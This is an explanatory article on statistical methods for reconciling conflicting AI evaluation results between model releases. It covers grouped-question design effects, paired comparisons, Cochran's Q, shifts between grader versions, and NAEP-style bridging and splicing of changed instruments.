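# Combining Conflicting Evaluation Results into One Trend Across AI Model Releases

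## What is being tracked, and with which instruments?

AI companies replace their language models every few months. Successive versions that one company publishes under one name, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, belong to the same release series. To find out whether a new version is more capable or safer than the last, and by how much, the developer and outside evaluators (government institutes, universities and commercial testing firms) give each version similar tests and compare the results. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a commercial testing firm, scored Fable 5 at 62 and Fable 5.1 at 66 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. By those scores alone, the series rose four points.

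An instrument is any repeatable way of scoring a model, and most evaluators use more than one. Two instruments can give different estimates of the size of an improvement, and sometimes only one shows any improvement.

What the evaluator really wants to know is the underlying quantity: the capability or safety property behind the scores, such as skill at mathematics or the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody observes it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "measurement construct" for this and defines it as "an abstract concept not directly measurable". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a tape. Mathematical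 skill covers an endless supply of problems, and a test contains a few hundred of them. The score also depends on how the test's authors worded the questions and on who marked the answers. As a rough formula:

score = underlying quantity + systematic error + random error

Evaluators can see only the left side and infer the rest, mostly by comparing instruments. Kearns explains that if two tests both measure mathematics, a model that does well on one should do well on the other, and the two should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a geography quiz. The second condition is hard to meet for language models. An earlier analysis of 591 models, which Kearns reviews, found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Agreement between two mathematics tests is therefore weaker evidence of a specifically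 mathematical skill than it would be for people.

### Three kinds of instrument

A benchmark suite is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's index, which combines nine tests that range from 40 hard science problems to 3,000 general questions and have weights between 5% and 15%. Running a suite takes little human labour, but the fees for the model under test add up to thousands of dollars. The Decoder reported that one full run of an earlier version of the index on Claude Opus 4.8 cost $4,970.

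The main advantage of a suite is that evaluators can test every release on the same questions. But fixed questions can leak, and a model trained on them may repeat answers from memory, a problem known as contamination. Kearns also notes that some answer keys contain mistakes, and that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores sharply. When the best models all score near the top, a test no longer separates them, and evaluators call it saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one test from its index in June for that reason.

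Human raters judge whether a model's answers are acceptable, or which of two answers is better. They can weigh things that no answer key covers, such as tone or whether a slide deck looks professional, but they are slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of real work tasks from 44 occupations, industry professionals compared models' work with a human expert's. One comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluating each model took nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours, which is a working year for one person.

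Raters also disagree. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law questions, all three human graders agreed perfectly in only 3 of 20 cases. Raters may also react to something other than quality. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but they acknowledge that experts could still have guessed which company's model wrote each one, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

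An automated grader is a program or language model that marks another model's answers. A language model used this way is usually called an "LLM-as-a-judge". These graders are attractive because they are cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, with list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). If an answer, its question and the grading instructions together take 1,000 tokens, marking 4,000 answers costs between 60 cents and $20, plus a little for the short verdicts. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

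Some automated graders choose an answer because of its position in a pair. Older studies found that automated graders also strongly favoured long answers, though Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in their 21 graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score and away from what they set out to measure. It advises them to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators can also use that sample to correct the grader's error.

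The three kinds overlap in practice. At least four of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index use a language model in the marking, so a benchmark score may include an automated grader's errors that aren't visible in the headline number.

### Reliability, validity and error

Reliability is how closely an instrument repeats its result when what it measures has not changed. A grader that marks the same 100 answers twice and reaches the same verdict on 98 of them is highly reliable.

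Validity is how well a result reflects the underlying quantity. A mathematics test written in dense legal English has poor validity because a model can fail it by misreading the questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes two kinds of validity failure from research on human testing. A test can leave out part of what it should cover, such as geometry in a mathematics test, or irrelevant factors can affect the score, as the legal English does.

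An instrument can be very reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues found two graders that repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored one position. Qwen 3 8B, the worse of the two, gave verdicts that were 19 percentage points off an even split between positions, even though the researchers presented every pair in both orders. A repeat test alone would not reveal this bias, because a grader that makes the same mistake every time passes it.

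Bias is error that runs in one direction and does not shrink with more data. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are truly acceptable and a lenient grader passes 65% on average. Its bias is 5 points whether it grades 400 answers or 400,000. A bias of exactly 5 points in both releases does not affect the trend, because it disappears when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but a bias that differs between the things being compared does distort the result. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), researchers wanted to count false claims by AI agents working in a team, but their grader flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Such reports were more common in some of the set-ups being compared than in others, so the error biased the comparison. Labels from three capable graders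 reproduced the problem under the same scoring rule, so a better grader would not have helped.

Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. If repeated runs of a test score 78 and 82 equally often, the average is 80, each run is 2 points away from it, and the variance is 2² = 4. The square root of the variance, here 2 points, is the standard deviation.

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have across repeats of the test with new questions of the same sort. For n independent questions, it equals the standard deviation of the individual question results divided by √n. If the questions are marked right or wrong and a share p are correct, this is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. With 400 questions and the same share correct, it would be 2 points.

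A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 80 out of 100, that is about 72% to 88%. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for random error, so if the grader is too lenient, the interval will be centred on the wrong value.

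Evaluators also have to choose which "true value" the interval is for. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the chance involved in which questions were included. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the one to use for judging whether a model got better at mathematics and not merely at these 1,000 problems.

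### Two meanings of "design effect"

The formula for the standard error assumes independent questions, and many tests break that assumption. Ten questions about one passage, or ten variants of one arithmetic problem, tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated questions. Survey statisticians since Leslie Kish in 1965 have called the resulting increase in variance the design effect. For groups of equal size m it is approximately

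design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. At ρ = 0 the grouping does no harm. At ρ = 1 a group of ten questions is worth a single question. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a 95% interval about 22% wider, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works out.

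Group size alone is a poor guide to the loss of precision, because ρ varies widely in practice. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a collection in which each template yields many variants. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed as narrow as before, and only 51% of them contained the true score when 95% should have. The estimate of ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for groups of ten. The observed spread grew by more than this implies, because drawing 100 templates used up a good part of a limited pool and made those scores unusually stable. For programming tasks grouped by software repository, Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.034, which gives a design effect of about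 1.3 for groups of ten.

Survey researchers also use "design effect" for the way a questionnaire's construction changes people's answers. *Design Effects in Web Surveys* (2008) varied the number of items on a screen, the response categories and the layout of a five-point scale. Dillman's *Design Effects in the Transition to Web-Based Surveys* also covers the unexpected influence of visual layout. Similar effects in AI evaluation come from a grader's leniency, the order of two answers, and a ceiling that good models hit. Below, "design effect" always means the inflation of variance by grouped items, and "instrument effect" means a systematic shift due to an instrument's construction. A design effect above 1 widens the interval around a score without shifting the score on average, whereas an instrument effect shifts the score and may leave the interval looking normal.

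### An invented example

Imagine a developer that has just published the fourth release in a series and compares it with the third. It has one instrument of each kind, with these results:

| Instrument | Material for each release | Release 3 | Release 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark suite | 1,000 questions in 100 groups of 10; the same questions both times | 77% correct | 80% correct | +3 points |
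| Human raters | 400 fresh prompts in 80 groups of 5 | 62% accepted | 60% accepted | −2 points |
| Automated grader | 4,000 fresh, independent prompts; the grader's version changed between releases | 70% accepted | 76% accepted | +6 points |

"Fresh" prompts are new for each release, so releases 3 and 4 answered different prompts. Averaging the three changes, which gives a gain of 2.3 points, would treat the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of acceptable answers as the same unit. It would also hide that the people who read the answers liked the new release slightly less.

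A conflict of this sort has four possible causes, and more than one can be at work at once.

The disagreement between the two results may be chance. The raters' drop of 2 points amounts to 8 answers out of 400, and a different batch of prompts could have reversed it. The benchmark's gain is 30 questions out of 1,000, and the questions come in groups within which results may be correlated.

An instrument may have changed. The new version of the automated grader could simply be more lenient, in which case some or all of the 6 points would have appeared even if the developer had published release 3 a second time. Such changes are routine. In its June revision, Artificial Analysis also replaced two tests with newer ones, gave a third a rotating panel of language-model judges and altered the weights. Its later listing puts the best configuration of Fable 5.1 at 50, down from 66 in September, most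 likely because the index had moved to a new version, not because the model had become less capable.

An instrument can also be biased even though it stayed the same. Suppose release 4 writes in a more confident style, and the automated grader passes confident answers too readily. Release 4's score then rises with no gain in quality. The human raters could equally be at fault if they mark down a new format they are not used to.

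Finally, the instruments may be measuring different things. Questions with one right answer test knowledge and reasoning, while a rater who accepts or rejects a whole answer also considers its length, layout and tone. The GDPval experts found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the appearance of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. If release 4 reasons better but writes worse than release 3, the suite score should rise and the raters' figure should fall, even if both are correct.

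## Could the disagreement be chance?

Chance is the easiest of the four causes to check because the evaluator needs only existing results. The evaluator calculates an error bar for each change between releases, then tests whether the changes differ by more than those error bars can explain.

A change is the difference between two scores. If each release answered its own independent questions, then

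standard error of the change = √(SE₃² + SE₄²)

where SE₃ and SE₄ are the standard errors of the scores of releases 3 and 4. In the invented example, the human raters' scores of 62% and 60% have standard errors of 2.43 and 2.45 points, so the change has one of 3.45 points, and the 95% interval around the 2-point drop runs from −8.8 to +4.8. The automated grader marked ten times as many answers. Its standard error is 0.99 points, and luck with the prompts can't plausibly explain a gain of 6.

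The same formula gives 1.84 points for the benchmark suite, but that figure is wrong because the suite's questions come in groups and both releases answered the same questions.

### Questions that come in groups

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual remedy for grouping, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences into language model evaluation. To calculate it, subtract the average score from each question's score and add up these deviations within each group. Then square each group's total, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions n:

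clustered SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)² )

When results within a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel before squaring, so the estimate is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model instead gets all of a group's questions right or all of them wrong, the deviations don't cancel and the standard error is larger.

Miller tried this on results from Anthropic's models. For DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. For RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

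An evaluator without question-level results can use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as a shortcut, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. The number of questions divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for the human ratings, which come in groups of five. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as about 222 independent ones. The standard error of the change grows by a factor of √1.8, from 3.45 to 4.6 points, and the interval now runs from −11.1 to +7.1.

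The problem is much more severe in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can pick the right inspection or repair for faulty industrial equipment. Its 5,180 main questions come from only 118 rules written by engineers, about 45 questions per rule. The paper reports a within-rule correlation of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions. This widens the 95% interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

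Those figures probably overstate the problem. When De Silva and colleagues calculated intervals directly, with each rule as one observation, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones (±4.14 points against ±1.28), a design effect of about 10. They also found that a model's accuracy varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.22. For questions marked right or wrong, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between single questions on the same rule. A value near 0.9 is what one would expect for the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which is a different quantity. The formula needs the correlation between single questions, so it is worth checking what a published ρ refers to before using it. Even at a design effect of 10, the top three models are too close to separate.

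Grouping judgments by prompt sometimes makes little difference. In Arena, members of the public compare models' answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so few prompts occur more than once. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that allowing for correlation within prompts left Arena's standard errors practically unchanged.

Two further corrections matter for small tests. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated grouped texts and found that accurate intervals need an adjustment for the number of groups as well as the effective sample size. This adjustment replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution. The value is 1.98 with 100 groups, which makes little difference, but 2.26 with 10 groups. The usual interval is also unreliable for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%, so it is poorly suited to rare safety failures.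 The Wilson formula works better near these extremes. For a score of 88% on 30 cases, Anglin calculates an interval of 76% to 99.6% with the usual formula and 72% to 95.5% with the Wilson formula.

### The same questions for both releases

If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation is gone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this comparison to explain why evaluators should give both models the same questions and analyse the difference question by question. A batch that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes most of its effect:

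variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how far the two models succeed on the same questions. The more they do, the smaller the error of the change.

With right-or-wrong marking, the whole calculation comes down to the questions on which the result changed. In the invented suite, both releases got 720 questions right and 150 wrong. Another 80 turned from wrong to right, and 50 turned from right to wrong. The change is (80 − 50)/1,000, or +3.0 points, and its paired standard error is

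√(80 + 50 − (80 − 50)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.14 points

compared with 1.84 for unpaired questions. The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's, also uses only the cases that changed, as *Biostatistics* explains for patients assessed before and after back surgery. Here it gives (80 − 50)²/(80 + 50) = 6.9, which chance alone would reach less than 1% of the time if the questions were independent.

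In a paired design, the evaluator still has to allow for grouping, but ρ is now the share of the variance in the differences between the two releases' scores that lies between groups, as defined in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). Suppose ten questions are variants of one hard template. Both releases do badly on all ten, so the scores within the group are strongly correlated, but subtracting one release's scores from the other's cancels the template's difficulty. The remaining correlation comes from a release's tendency to gain or lose on a whole template at once. It is often weaker than the correlation of the scores, but not always. If the developer trained release 4 on one question format, all ten answers could flip together. A ρ estimated from individual scores can therefore be too high or too low for the differences.

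With ρ = 0.1 for the differences, the suite's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the standard error rises from 1.14 to 1.57 points. The 95% interval for the gain is now −0.1 to +6.1 points. The gain was statistically significant before the correction for grouping, but it now narrowly misses the usual threshold.

De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models on DiagnosticIQ with a paired test. The t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) was 1.43 when they treated all 5,180 questions as independent and 0.66 when they used rules as the unit. Grouping thus reduced the t statistic by a factor of about 2.2, while it widened the intervals around single scores by a factor of 3.2. A data set's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found the same with 1,000 rows of grouped document data, which were equivalent to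 about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

Published scores often come without question-level results, so outsiders can't calculate a paired standard error. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. For the suite this gives 1.3 points, close to the 1.14 above. The rule doesn't account for grouping, and Wang checked it only on tests of correctness.

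### Running the same test twice

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents, which work through a software problem in many steps. They ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero did not help much. One agent built on Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Some of these gaps are large enough that a company could mistake them for progress between releases.

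Scores on other tests vary less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times and got the same score every time on 48 of them. Evaluators need to measure this variation for each test and agent.

They do not need to add it to the standard error, however. If each release answers each question once, the right and wrong marks already contain it, because

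total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. An error bar based on the spread of total scores across reruns of a test captures only prediction noise. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, for using this kind of error bar. It suits what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's exact questions, but it is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

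Reruns are more useful for shrinking the error, because an evaluator can average several answers to each question. Miller calculates that if the questions' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

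Averaging helps much more when combined with pairing. Wang gives figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the models answer different questions, with one answer per question, the difference between their scores must be 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of questions, and most of the remaining noise is the kind that averaging removes.

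Detecting small gains still takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs to detect, and a 1-point gain takes four times as many, about 36.

The evaluator must average within each prompt before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts to find out how often models recommend a particular estate agent, car seller or insurance broker. After allowing for correlation within prompts, the sample was equivalent to 407 independent answers.

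Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes the noise between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers cannot reduce that variance. The evaluator would also be testing the model in a setting its users may never use.

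### Do the instruments differ by more than their errors?

Here are the three changes with their errors before and after the corrections for pairing and grouping, in percentage points:

| Instrument | Change | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark suite | +3.0 | 1.84 | 1.57 | −0.1 to +6.1 |
| Human raters | −2.0 | 3.45 | 4.6 | −11.1 to +7.1 |
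| Automated grader | +6.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +4.1 to +7.9 |

The grader's error stays the same because its prompts were fresh and independent.

Cochran's Q tests whether the changes differ by more than such errors would produce. It comes from meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies. *Comparison of commonly used methods in random effects meta-analysis* gives it as

Q = Σ wᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)², with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

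where dᵢ is the change on instrument i and d̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by the w's. Each instrument's distance from the average counts for more if its error is small. If all k instruments had the same true change, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and would average k − 1, which is 2 for three instruments.

The weighted average using the naive errors is 4.9 points, which serves only as a reference point for the test, not as an estimate of the trend. The suite contributes about 1.1 to Q, the raters 4.0 and the grader 1.3, for a total of 6.3 when summed before rounding. Chance alone would produce a Q at least that large about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04), so the instruments conflict by the usual 5% threshold.

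This result is fragile. With the corrected errors, Q falls to 4.9 and p rises to about 0.085, which counts as a conflict at the 10% threshold that Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, teaches for this test, but not at the 5% threshold. A larger problem is that the grader's standard error covers only chance variation in which prompts were sampled, not the switch to a new grader version. The evaluator should correct the grader's scores and rerun the test before calling this a conflict. Q also relies on a point meaning the same thing on every instrument, which is not true here.

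(The name can confuse. A different test, also called Cochran's Q, compares several models on the same right-or-wrong items, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the name in that sense.)

A high p-value would not show that the instruments agree. JBI, an organisation that trains reviewers of health research, warns that real differences may exist even when Q is not significant, because most analyses include few studies. An evaluator with three instruments could miss real differences for the same reason.

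The changes measured by the suite and the raters differ by 5 points. The standard error of that gap is √(1.57² + 4.6²), or about 4.9 points, so chance could easily have produced it. But this comparison can reliably detect only large gaps. To have an 80% chance of finding a gap at the 5% threshold, the true gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is nearly 14 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the raters. For them to detect a 3-point change with the same reliability, the developer would need about 7,500 prompts per release instead of 400.

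In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models harmful requests with reasoning mode off and on. On prompts with answers in both modes, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points from smallest to largest. Paired tests detected the increase only at the three smaller sizes. Reasoning may still make the largest model less safe, since the estimate points the same way and the test may just have been too small to detect the increase.

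An interval is more informative than "no significant difference". The suite's change exceeds the raters' by 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +15. To claim that the two agree, the developer would have to decide beforehand what gap is too small to matter, say up to 3 points either way, and then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fall within that range.

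## Did the instrument change between releases?

In the invented example, one version of the automated grader marked release 3 and a newer version marked release 4, so the 6-point rise reflects changes in both the model and the grader. To separate the two, the developer re-marks the 4,000 stored answers from release 3 with the newer version, which accepts 76.7% of them, compared with 70% for the older version.

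apparent change = change in the model + change in the grader

76 − 70 = (76 − 76.7) + (76.7 − 70)

+6 = −0.7 + 6.7

When the same version of the grader marks both releases, the 6-point rise becomes a 0.7-point fall. The standard error of the fall is √(0.767 × 0.233/4,000 + 0.76 × 0.24/4,000), or 0.95 points. The 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +1.2, so the grader's scores are no longer clear evidence of a change in either direction.

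The correction lowers Cochran's Q only from 4.9 to 4.3 (p ≈ 0.12). Before it, the grader's result was far above the raters'. Now the grader's result is close to theirs but 3.7 points below the suite's.

### New grader versions

If newer graders were always stricter, evaluators could allow for it in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested that assumption on three pairs of models with downloadable weights, which kept the models fixed during the study: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The old and new version in each pair scored the same 348 machine learning research proposals under the same instructions. Of these, 48 formed an anchor set, which evaluators rescore to detect changes in an instrument. The other 300 showed whether the anchor results held more widely.

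Qwen became more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores, on both the anchors and the wider pool. Gemma became stricter by 0.30 on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, where the interval included zero. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals.

Each result needs a different remedy. Qwen's scores mostly moved together, so an evaluator can correct the average by subtracting the shift. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. No single correction fits both, so the evaluator has to rescore the old material with the new version or keep using the old version. Mistral's scores contain almost no information to correct, and Zhang and Yang advise against using such a grader.

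The set of proposals in the top 30% also changed by 37% to 59%, depending on the pair. Much of this is noise, because rerunning the same version also changes the set. Switching versions added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grader calls on anchors before a new version is used for anything important. The evaluator first looks for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in ranking larger than a rerun produces, and only then for a plain shift in scores. The check gave the expected kind of diagnosis on two later pairs of versions, but the anchors predicted the size of a shift poorly. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the pool.

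Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found shifts in both directions as well. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Old version | New version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
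| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts in severity (how harshly a rater marks) were too large to be plausibly due to chance. At a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the pupils' average score would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Checking each version's correlation with human scores would not have revealed the shift, because the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.53.

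Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. The random error in a single calibration still had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so a school's result could be off by about 13 points in either direction. Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting it. With 20 essays marked by both versions, a paired test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smaller 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

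### Edited prompts, scaffolds and test questions

Changing a grader's instructions can also change its marks, even when the model behind it stays the same. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a grader to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its marks for assistant answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of five criteria. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions without changing their meaning, the order of the graders from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). It is safest to treat a grader with an edited prompt or rubric as a new version.

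Scores for AI agents also depend on the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it, and on the token budget, which limits how much the model can read and write before the run stops. If the developer doubles the budget between releases, release 4 may finish tasks that release 3 could also have finished with the larger budget. Re-marking stored answers can't reveal this, because the answers depend on the settings. The developer has to run release 3 again under the new settings, which is only possible while release 3 is still available. Ideally, the developer would run both releases in both the old and new scaffolds, since a scaffold designed around release 4 may handicap release 3.

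Test authors also replace questions. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has done this with its task suite. The usual remedy is to compare releases only on questions that both editions share, but those questions must appear under the same conditions. Buros, a testing centre that investigated an odd change in Florida's third-grade results in 2006, concluded that the most likely cause was a change in where the shared, or anchor, questions appeared in the test.

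### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell steeply among the 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among the 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP officials had delayed publishing the results. They doubted the drop, partly because test publishers and state officials had seen nothing like it in their own results.

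Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the decline in 1986 reading scores. They could not rule out an effect from changes in the assessment or estimate its size from existing data. A government panel blamed those changes for the decline. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the school year and answered more background questions. One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real, citing a move away from phonics teaching.

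To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 test to samples of pupils in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported their conclusion that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The steep drop probably arose because pupils had met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick and colleagues' best-known advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Chall was therefore right that reading had declined, but most of the measured drop was false. Zwick and colleagues still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend report.

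### Bridging runs and splicing

In a bridging run, evaluators score the same material with both the old and new versions of an instrument. They then join, or splice, the two series by correcting for the average difference between the versions. NAEP did this in 1988, using comparable samples of pupils instead of the same material.

The correction has its own error. Suppose the developer had not kept release 3's 4,000 answers and had both grader versions mark 300 new ones from the same model. The old version accepts 210 of them (70%) and the new version 230 (76.7%). Behind the net difference of 20, the new version accepts 26 answers that the old one rejected and rejects 6 that the old one accepted. The paired formula gives the correction a standard error of √(32 − 20²/300)/300, or 1.85 points. The spliced trend is then

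change = 6.0 − 6.7 = −0.7 points

standard error = √(0.99² + 1.85²) = 2.1 points

The interval runs from −4.8 to +3.4, more than twice as wide as when the new version re-marked everything. Marking more answers from release 4 would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 300 answers in the bridge.

Splice error affects every comparison across the join. It does not affect comparisons within one edition, as *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* notes for an international reading test. The variances of independent splices add, so a series with four splices, each with the same error as this one, would have a splice error of √4 × 1.85, or 3.7 points, between its first and last segments. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, includes this kind of error when it decides whether a trend is statistically significant.

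With more complex scales, simulation can carry the splice error through to the final results. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) join successive calibrations of Duolingo's English test. Their model produces many plausible sets of question difficulties. They calculate a separate splice for each of 200 sets and apply it to that set, so the spread of the final results includes the splice error.

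Subtracting one correction also assumes that the new version shifted both releases equally. The Gemma result shows how that can fail: if release 4's answers are better than release 3's, a correction estimated on release 3 may not suit them. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, a paper for NAEP's governing board, ranks bridges by what survives when such an assumption fails:

- A bronze bridge puts a few old questions into the new test. If it fails, only an imprecise trend on those questions remains, and perhaps not even that.
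- A silver bridge gives both complete tests at the second date. If it fails, the old trend is intact up to that date and a new one starts there.
- A gold bridge gives both complete tests at both dates. If it fails, there are still two complete trends to report.

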